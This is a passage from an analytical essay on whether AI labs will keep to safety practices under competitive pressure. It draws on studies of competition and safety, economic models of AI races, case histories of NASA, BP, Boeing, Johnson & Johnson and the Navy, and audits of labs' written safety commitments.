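Bennett and colleagues accept that their result does not prove cause, because garages choose where to open. But garages facing more competition were more lenient only with cars built in 2000 or earlier, and another explanation would have to account for that. The state allowed these cars to take the test with two of their self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. This made it easier for a mechanic to erase a fault and pass an older car before the fault reappeared.

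That finding may matter more to a forecaster than the average effect. A lab's record of keeping to its rules against a strong rival is less impressive if outsiders could check compliance than if violations would have gone unnoticed. The finding also suggests watching newcomers closely. Forty per cent of new garages stopped testing within a year, and those facing rivals had the most to gain from a reputation for easy passes.

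The comparison with AI is limited because motorists wanted the illegal service and knew where to find it, whereas few customers ask an AI lab to skip a safety test. But customers do want the best model early and may leave for a rival that offers it. In New York, the fixed price also prevented competition on price. Carmakers do compete on price, yet Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of emissions data from cars on the road that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on pollution limits.

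### Whether a threatened organization freezes or gambles

These studies agree that pressure usually makes safety somewhat worse. Two older theories of how organizations respond to trouble make different predictions, so how much an observer should expect a lab to repeat its past behavior depends partly on which theory they use.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that threatened organizations become rigid. Leaders consult fewer sources of information, decisions move up to a small group, and people fall back on what they know best. This works well when the danger is familiar and badly when it is new. On this theory, a lab that has tested every model before release will probably keep testing under threat, and a lab that usually launches first and fixes problems later will probably keep doing that. The record is a good guide if it shows what the lab does routinely.

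*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) says that an organization judges its results against targets based on its own past and on similar organizations. When it falls short, it looks for a remedy, and later researchers who developed the theory expected it to accept more risk in doing so. A lab that was careful while it led the field might therefore take more risks once it slipped to third place, and its careful record would mislead an observer. March and Shapira later added that an organization close to collapse may focus on survival instead of its target, which can make it cautious again.

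Madsen's airlines fit this extended version fairly well. Accidents were most likely when airlines were near their profit goal, where a small saving could determine whether they reached it. Airlines far below the goal could not plausibly have closed the gap by cutting maintenance. Rigidity could also explain why airlines in deep trouble were safer, if they fell back on established procedures. The accident figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

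A rigid company may still break the law. Staw's earlier study with Szwajkowski (1975), which Bennett and colleagues cite, found that companies in industries with scarce resources broke the law more often. Breaking the law may itself have been the routine in some of those industries. That would also explain why a company's industry predicted antitrust offences better than the company itself did.

A successful lab may still be unsafe. Mishina and colleagues (2010) studied large American manufacturers and found that companies that beat their own targets or investors' expectations were more likely to act illegally. They suggest that success can make managers overconfident, and that it raises the standard the company must meet next time. If the second explanation is right, a high performer ends up in the same position as Caskey and Ozel's companies, with a demanding target just within reach.

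This conflicts with Madsen's finding that airlines far above their goals had fewer accidents. But accidents and price fixing are different outcomes. A rich airline can buy newer aircraft and train its crews better, while money does not stop a manager from fixing prices. For a lab, wealth probably helps with safety work that is expensive but uncontroversial. It is less reassuring about whether the lab would stop selling the product that made it rich.

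An observer should therefore find out how far ahead of or behind its target the lab was in the earlier crisis. If the lab was already well ahead or hopelessly behind when it delayed a model, the delay was less likely to affect whether it met the target. A delay is stronger evidence if it made the lab miss a target it could otherwise have reached.

### Economic models of an AI race

The measured effects come from ordinary competition, where a garage that loses one customer can win another. In crunch time, rivals may instead be competing for one enormous prize and putting everyone at risk. Nobody has data on such a race, so economists have modeled it, and their conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions they make.

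Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes their model. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, but an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, including those that had nothing to do with it.

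As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and the probability of a harmful outcome rises. One explanation is that a firm with one rival can remove a large part of the total danger by slowing down, while a firm with nine rivals would lose its chance at the prize and leave the danger almost the same.

The model also has firms racing when the expected value of success has become negative. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 200, and four firms are racing with equal chances. The probability of catastrophe is 20% if all four race and 19% if one drops out. A firm that stays in the race can expect:

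0.25 × 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 200 = −20

A firm that drops out wins nothing and still bears the risk from the other three:

−0.19 × 200 = −38

So each firm keeps racing, although all four would do better if nobody raced and each got zero. This assumes that a firm that drops out is still exposed to the catastrophe. If dropping out let it escape, it would get zero instead of −38 and would leave.

In this model, a firm can sometimes improve the outcome for everyone by committing to go slower, because its competitors should then slow down too. They have to believe the commitment, which is easier if the firm has a record of restraint that put it at a disadvantage. The model is also a reason to take executives' calls for common rules more seriously, though not as promises. A firm may sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Amodei and Altman agree that AI development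 needs to slow down, but that is compatible with both their companies racing.

A lab short of computing power will not necessarily be more careful. When few firms are in the race, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can put more into both safety and competing.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask more narrowly when a firm will release a system that may be unsafe. In their two-period model, a firm can launch in the first period, or test the system internally and decide in the second whether to launch. Launching reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm. Internal tests catch only some problems.

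They begin with a firm that has no competitors. Let a safe launch earn 1 in each period, let λ be the probability that the system is unsafe, and let L be what the firm must pay if it causes harm. The weight of the second period is δ, and β is the probability that testing detects an unsafe system. When either choice would be profitable, the firm launches immediately if:

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L > 0

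The first two terms are the expected profit from launching now. The last term is the value of learning from real use what the tests would have missed, and it shrinks to zero as testing becomes perfect. Better tests therefore make waiting more attractive.

A competitor gives a firm a reason to launch early, because the first to launch keeps a larger share of the market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe system with the whole market earns 100 per period. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe launch costs 500, and testing is perfect. A firm that launches alone in the first period expects to earn 80 and lose 100, a net loss of 20, so without competition it would wait. But if both systems are safe, a firm that launched before its rival keeps 80% of the market in the second period instead of 50%, which is worth 30. The table shows what a firm gains by launching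 early instead of waiting.

| Rival's choice | Both systems share the same flaws | The systems' flaws are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Rival waits | 24 − 20 = +4 | 19.2 − 20 = −0.8 |
| Rival launches early | 24 − 10 = +14 | 19.2 − 10 = +9.2 |

If the two systems share the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time, so the expected gain from being first is 80% of 30, or 24. If their flaws are unrelated, both are safe only 64% of the time, and the gain falls to 19.2. If the rival also launches early, the firms split the market and the expected loss in the first period halves to 10. Launching early then keeps the firm from coming second.

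When the systems share flaws, each firm launches early whatever the other does, and both end up 10 worse off than if they had waited. This race to the bottom becomes more likely as labs build their systems in more similar ways. When the flaws are unrelated, each firm launches or waits according to what it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute a rush in this case to fear of missing out. An observer would then need to know what a lab believes about its rivals, because two equally careful labs could behave in opposite ways.

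Competition can also make firms wait too long. If the first firm to launch keeps only 55% of the market, being first is worth 5 instead of 30. If the firms' systems share flaws, a firm that joins an early rival gains 4 and loses 10, so it does better to let the rival discover whether such systems are safe. Where internal tests are poor, both firms might profit from an early launch, but each prefers the other to take the risk. As the probability of danger rises, firms in the model go from rushing to waiting too long, and eventually none launches early even without coordination.

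Much depends on the assumption that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a model whose weights have been stolen. An early launch has no value as an experiment if the harm cannot be reversed. The Chicago model is a better guide to a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, while *AI Safety and Competition* is a better guide to faults that a lab could correct.

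The advantage of being first is likely to grow in crunch time. Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better AI can use it to build the next version faster, which makes its lead harder to close. In their model, a firm gets the advantage by releasing its system, but a lab could get the faster development through the purely internal use that Cotra warns about.

### Matching a past test to the coming one

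The measured effects are moderate: about 12% more injuries near a profit target, 20% more adverse effects after a December approval, and one more failing car in 80 passed for each extra rival. These are averages under ordinary pressure, and an observer cannot use them as likelihood ratios for a lab's decision in crunch time. An observer can use them to choose which of the lab's earlier tests to compare with the coming one. If the lab will face a close rival with a model ready to sell, a launch it delayed while a competitor took its customers is better evidence of how it will act than its refusal to be hurried by its own launch date.

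| Pressure | Behaviour it tends to produce | Where the effect is likely to be stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Approval after a hastier review | Work has piled up, and the harm from a mistake would appear late |
| Profit target just within reach | Heavier workloads and cuts to training or oversight | A small saving decides whether the company meets the target |
| Low profits | Somewhat more accidents | The company is small or loosely supervised |
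| Rivals for the same customers | Lenient checks | Cheating is easy, customers can leave, or the company is new |
| Race for one large prize | Speed at the expense of safety | There are many firms, and being first brings a lasting lead |

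## Five organizations that were tested twice

Averages over thousands of car inspections or drug approvals show how pressure tends to change behavior, but a forecaster usually has to judge one organization from one or two episodes. We can check that kind of judgement on organizations that have been through two serious tests, by asking what a careful outsider would have predicted after the first and comparing the answer with what happened in the second. The five organizations here are NASA, BP, Boeing, Johnson & Johnson and the US Navy. Most of the evidence comes from official inquiries, whose investigators had internal memos and sworn testimony, so a fair test has to leave out anything that outsiders could not have known before the second episode.

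### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but the cold that morning had stiffened them.

The weakness had been known since 1977, when a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly, although its designers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had expected it to close. An engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned part of a ring, though nobody had expected gas to reach the rings. Yet the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that as more damage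 appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. In 1985, Marshall's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, and then waived it for six flights in a row.

NASA was also trying to fly far more often. It had promised routine, economical access to space, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. According to the Presidential Commission, the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the system, and NASA probably could not have managed the 15 it scheduled for 1986. Some contract workers put in 72 hours a week or more. Forecasts showed that later crews would have much less simulator time than they needed.

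On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and one of those joints had leaked badly. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last moment, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it.

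Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

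In testimony to the Presidential Commission, Lund later explained the change. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly. That night, its staff were trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they could not. There was too little cold-weather data to prove either claim, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

The Presidential Commission was surprised that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the people who approved it had known all the facts.

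### How deviations came to seem normal

After years of work on the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that most of the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that the rules had allowed the standard of safety to slip. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. It begins when something behaves in a way its design does not allow, such as gas reaching an O-ring. Engineers formally recognize the problem, study it and find a reason to think the next flight will be safe. Managers accept the risk, and the flight succeeds. After that, similar damage looks familiar unless it is clearly worse.

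Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have already seen. No single step looks reckless, but after five steps they could be accepting about two and a half times the original damage (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). A forecaster looking for this gradual change should therefore compare an organization's current standard with its first one, because last year's will differ only slightly.

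NASA's second accident provided a test of the two explanations, which imply different remedies. If the main problem was that bad news did not reach senior officials, better reporting lines should have solved it. But if managers and engineers had come to share a mistaken idea of what was normal, senior officials could have heard the same news and accepted it too.

### The years between the accidents

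NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. It moved control of the programme to headquarters in Washington and created a new safety office there. President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reported that several actions had reduced the demand for shuttle flights.

The new safety office did not get the direct authority that the investigators had recommended. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Outsiders could see this by 1990, when the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that NASA had no independent and effective safety organization.

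Later reviews also raised concerns. In 1999, an independent team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. In 2002, a task force supported by RAND, a research institute, reported that there was no truly independent safety group with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. Meanwhile, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) was published after the accident, but the warnings it collects all predate it.

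Outsiders also had reasons for optimism. A standing safety panel concluded in 1996 that the latest cost-saving reorganization had not created unacceptable risks. In 2001, a NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk more than fivefold. Above all, the shuttle had flown 87 missions since Challenger without losing a crew.

That last fact was weaker evidence than it seemed. In 1989, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had cited estimates that between 97% and 99% of shuttle flights would succeed. With a 98% chance of success each time, the chance of 87 successes in a row is:

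0.98^87 ≈ 17%

If NASA had made the shuttle four times as safe, with a 99.5% chance of success on each flight, the same run would have had a 65% chance. The clean record was therefore about 3.7 times as likely with the safer shuttle. An observer who began with even odds between the two should have ended up about 79% sure that the shuttle had become safer, with roughly one chance in five that the risk was still one in fifty per flight.

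### Columbia

Pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, although the design rules did not allow it. At first, engineers considered this dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that after many safe landings, managers came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem. The board described this change using Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance."

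The deadline this time was 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2. The station was late and over budget, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. By late 2002, it had less than 16 months to launch ten flights. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials later denied there had been undue pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the investigators found the employees more convincing.

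In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the tank and struck one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts wanted to record it as an anomaly, which would have required the agency to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before flying again. NASA had done this for every earlier loss that it had noticed from the same part of the tank. This time, managers asked for a study instead and let its due date slip until after the next two flights. Delaying the first of those flights would have kept a station crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet.

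NASA's head of safety examined the reasoning at the review before that flight, and the participants accepted the foam as a known risk. Senior officials knew about the foam and approved the launch anyway. This fits Vaughan's explanation better than the idea that better reporting would have been enough.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers wanted to know who was asking and whether anyone had a mandatory requirement for the pictures, and the requests failed. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the debris used to calibrate their computer model. Safety representatives attended the meetings but raised no effective challenge. On 1 February, hot gas entered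 the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

In 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris struck the shuttle Atlantis, and controllers promptly had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a heat-shield tile and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate lay beneath it. Fourteen years later, managers had a similar warning about Columbia but declined to look for damage. As Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, the Columbia investigators had no confidence that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

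An outsider could have predicted part of this. In 1990, a White House advisory committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years, and probably before it finished the space station. NASA did lose Columbia before finishing the station, but 13 years after the warning. The cause was harder to foresee. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the risk of losing a shuttle because its heat-shield tiles failed at about one in 1,000 per flight, and attributed 40% of that risk to debris. This implies only about a 3.5% chance of losing a shuttle to debris hitting the tiles over the 88 flights from the return to service through Columbia's last, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a different part of the heat shield.

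### BP at Texas City and in the Gulf of Mexico

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an outdated vent system and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, traced the disaster to failings at every level of BP. Executives had sought a 25% cut in fixed costs at the refineries after a merger in 1998, and another 25% cut for 2005 despite serious problems at Texas City.

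A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported in January 2007 on all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. A company can reduce slips and falls without making a major leak less likely. BP replaced its chief executive that year, adopted a new safety management system, and appointed an independent expert to monitor the refineries.

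Outsiders soon had evidence that the repairs were incomplete. In October 2009, the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record $87 million penalty against BP, largely for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix.

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Visiting executives were on board that day, partly to celebrate the rig's seven years without an injury that cost a working day. The well was about six weeks behind schedule. BP's staff and the rig's crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the cement at the bottom had not sealed the well. The national commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that many of the companies' riskier choices had saved them time and money.

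BP's earlier record justified a higher estimate of the chance of another major accident, because managers were still taking reassurance from the same measure and the workplace agency had found unfinished repairs. But the record was an incomplete warning, since the Baker panel and the independent monitor had examined refineries, and drilling was a separate business. BP also shared responsibility at Macondo with Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. The commission concluded that the causes were common across the industry, so some of what looks like BP's character should be counted in the base rate for deep-water drilling.

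### Boeing's software and a missing set of bolts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had persuaded regulators to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described in 2020 how competition with Airbus had shaped Boeing's choices. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the new model without costly simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any. The committee also heard from Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, who had urged Boeing in 2018 to halt production because tired workers were falling behind and doing jobs out of order.

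Boeing redesigned the software, dismissed its chief executive and created a safety committee on its board. In January 2021, it admitted that employees had deceived the regulator. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion and avoid further wrongdoing for three years, and in exchange prosecutors suspended the case.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a door plug, a panel the size of a door, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about 16,000 feet above Oregon. No one died. Workers at Renton had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. No one had recorded the removal, which would have prompted an inspection. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. For at least ten years, staff had been failing to follow the procedure for recording removed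 parts, and Boeing's attempts to correct this had not worked.

Pierson's testimony, public since 2019, was a better guide to the door plug accident than MCAS was, because it concerned work at the same factory. An observer who concentrated on MCAS would have watched for another dangerous design or another deception of the regulator. Although the testimony did not show that the accident was likely on any given aircraft, it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that new software and a new board committee would fix problems on the production line, and to look for defects there before the next accident.

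### A good record that misled

In the autumn of 1982, someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary McNeil made the painkiller, recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, which cost more than $100 million. It then brought Tylenol back in packaging that made tampering easier to spot. The recall became a standard business-school example of a company that put its customers first.

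McNeil did much worse when the fault was its own. Customers began complaining in 2008 that some of its medicines smelled musty, but the main recalls came only in late 2009 and January 2010. When some packets of the painkiller Motrin proved defective, the company hired contractors to pose as customers and buy them from shops. In April 2010, McNeil recalled more than 130 million bottles of children's medicines after inspectors found serious faults at its factory in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. That September, the chief executive of Johnson & Johnson told a House committee that the secret purchases had been a mistake. In 2015, McNeil pleaded guilty to selling liquid medicines that contained metal particles.

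The complete recall in 1982 may have been the best way to save the Tylenol brand, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than its cost suggests. The deaths were already national news, the company had not caused them, and customers were unlikely to buy Tylenol again until they trusted it. In 2008 and 2009, the company could hope to deal with its problems quietly, and a prompt recall would have drawn attention to its own mistakes.

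The two tests were also 27 years apart, and most of the people involved had changed. An observer in 2008 could reasonably have expected Johnson & Johnson to respond well to another public poisoning, but the Tylenol recall was much weaker evidence of whether McNeil would report its own manufacturing faults. By January 2010, the Food and Drug Administration had published a warning letter about the slow response to the musty smell, and an observer should have given that letter more weight than the earlier recall.

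### The Navy's submarines after the Thresher

The US Navy's nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Two months later, the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure its submarines could keep water out and return to the surface if flooding began. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could go until it had been independently recertified.

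The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared SUBSAFE with the shuttle programme. A submarine's programme manager, who is responsible for its budget and schedule, can relax a safety requirement only with approval from both the office that sets technical requirements and a separate organization that checks compliance. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled the schedule and budget and could also waive its own technical rules.

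The Navy also worked to remember its failures by training staff on the loss of two submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion. The related programme that runs the Navy's nuclear reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident since 1996. NASA had no comparable training for its new engineers.

The reform did not succeed at once. The Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. It was not SUBSAFE certified because the Navy needed submarines at sea and had postponed the Scorpion's full safety overhaul. The cause of the sinking remains uncertain. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, but an observer in 1968 might well have expected more losses after seeing the Navy lose two submarines in five years and put off its own safety work under pressure.

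The checking wasn't perfect either. In 2021, the metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted to falsifying strength tests on steel castings, many of them for Navy submarines. The Navy's checks had missed this from 1985 until 2017, so strong designs and safety margins probably contributed to SUBSAFE's success along with inspection. The Navy also faced less commercial pressure than BP or Boeing, and the Columbia investigators considered SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget cuts. Its record is evidence that an organization can protect a safety system from pressure, but weaker evidence that a company with close rivals would do so.

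### What set the Navy apart

The Navy differed most clearly from the other four organizations in who held stop authority, the recognized power to halt a launch, release or other risky step. In the Navy, people who were not responsible for the schedule held part of that power. The other four also had safety or quality staff, some of whom raised concerns, but the managers who would suffer from a delay could usually overrule or ignore them.

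| Organization | What changed after the first episode | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | New booster joint and a safety office at headquarters | Shuttle managers controlled both the schedule and exceptions to safety rules |
| BP | New safety system and an independent monitor for refineries | Drilling lay outside the monitor's work |
| Boeing | Redesigned flight software and a board safety committee | Factory workers often failed to record removed parts |
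| Johnson & Johnson | Packaging that revealed tampering | McNeil could delay or conceal recalls of its own faulty products |
| US Navy | Recertification of each submarine, with outside approval of exceptions | Submarines awaiting their full overhaul, and suppliers' test results |

The breadth of the reform mattered too. NASA fixed the booster joint, and the joint did not destroy another shuttle, but NASA did not apply the lesson about accepting damage when it dealt with the foam. The Navy treated the failed pipe joint as one example of a wider danger and set requirements for everything that could let water in or prevent a submarine from surfacing.

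In most of these cases, an observer could have checked both signs before the second episode. Auditors described the dependence of NASA's safety staff 13 years before Columbia, and the limits of the Baker panel's work were public three years before Deepwater Horizon. The Boeing case is less clear, because outsiders could see the factory complaints but probably not how often workers had failed to record removed parts.

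### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After an accident, the warnings that preceded it stand out from all the others. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Presidential Commission judged Challenger a predictable accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likewise held that the loss of Columbia was not a random event. Both had good reasons, but which flight ended in disaster was still a matter of chance. Investigators eventually found seven flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, and six of them landed safely. Someone who judged NASA only by outcomes would, six times out of seven, have approved of its decision to keep flying. An organization's record should therefore include risky decisions that turned out well.

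Some criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the evidence was available at the time. On the night before Challenger's launch, someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold was not the problem. But the people in the discussion compared only damaged flights. When the Presidential Commission counted all the flights, it found damage on all four with rings at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

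The same check can clear an organization of blame. Five of the seven known foam losses were on Columbia's flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious pattern. The Board then found that cameras had recorded the relevant part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but on only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30. Columbia probably stood out because NASA had more pictures of its flights.

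These five histories have a similar weakness. NASA, BP and Boeing are familiar examples because something went wrong twice, while few people write about a company that had one accident, changed little and had no more. This can be misleading. Suppose 100 organizations have a serious accident, and 80 of them leave their safety staff dependent on the managers whose work they check.

| | Second accident | No second accident | Total |
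|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent safety staff | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Independent safety staff | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Of the 22 repeaters, 20 (91%) had dependent safety staff, but so did 60 of the 78 other organizations (77%). The likelihood ratio is 0.91 divided by 0.77, or about 1.2, so finding dependent safety staff would raise the estimated chance of a second accident only from 22% to 25%. Someone who studied only the repeaters might think it was a nearly perfect warning sign. For the same reason, we can't estimate how common repetition is from the number of repeaters among these five organizations. Among the banks hit hardest in 1998, where the researchers counted every bank that survived to 2006, fewer than half did badly again.

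A better test would compare organizations with and without independent checks, whether or not they had accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported one such comparison. Before US Air Force launches, engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit free of schedule and cost pressure, separately verify that the rocket is ready. These launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Differences in rockets, budgets and customers could explain much of this gap, so a forecaster should not credit all of it to the independent check. But because the comparison includes successful launches, it is better evidence for giving independent checkers the authority to stop work than another account of a disaster would be.

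## How AI labs have kept and revised their written safety promises

No AI lab has been through two disasters like those at NASA or BP. But the leading labs have made written safety promises since 2023, and outsiders can compare each promise with what the lab later did and any wording that replaced it.

An auditor can sort a lab's promises into four groups: kept, broken, revised and untested. The lab kept a promise if the situation it covers arose and the lab did what it had promised, and broke it if the lab did something else. A revised promise is one the lab changed before that situation arose. An untested promise still stands, but the situation it covers has never arisen.

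In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October 2026. Anthropic kept this promise, although it called it a goal rather than a hard commitment and judged the result itself. xAI had promised to share test results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It broke that promise when it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which labs usually report such results.

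Anthropic also once promised to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it could not secure them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026, before it had ever applied. The same revision added a promise of outside review for heavily redacted risk reports on very capable models. Anthropic (2026) said at the time that its models did not yet require this review, so the promise was untested.

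Revisions need the most care, because a lab that rewrote every promise just before it took effect would never break one. For each revision, an auditor should record the date, how soon the old wording would have applied, and whether the lab told readers what it had changed. If outsiders cannot tell what happened, the auditor should leave the outcome blank instead of assuming the worst.

### Promises to the White House

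In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

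The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero here means that a company had not published enough evidence, not necessarily that it broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate either. In a four-way audit, a promise from a company with no such models would count as untested.

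The scores are therefore a better guide to how well companies document their work than to how they behave under pressure. Few of the 30 indicators would have forced a company to delay a product, so even OpenAI's 83% is weak evidence that it holds back when doing so hurts its business.

### What the safety frameworks commit labs to

Safety frameworks are more relevant to crunch time because they cover decisions about dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, scoring each from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and makes decisions about risks.

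The twelve companies' median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, followed by the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Low scores are unsurprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. But a company that copied the best of the twelve's provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

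For a forecaster, the most important weakness is how much the frameworks leave to the lab's discretion. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the final decisions belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management, which is a strength because this kind of check mattered in the Navy's submarine programme. Few of the other frameworks give the power to call a stop to anyone outside the management team that wants to launch the product.

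These grades apply to documents, so a lab can score well and then ignore what it wrote. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that scored 34%.

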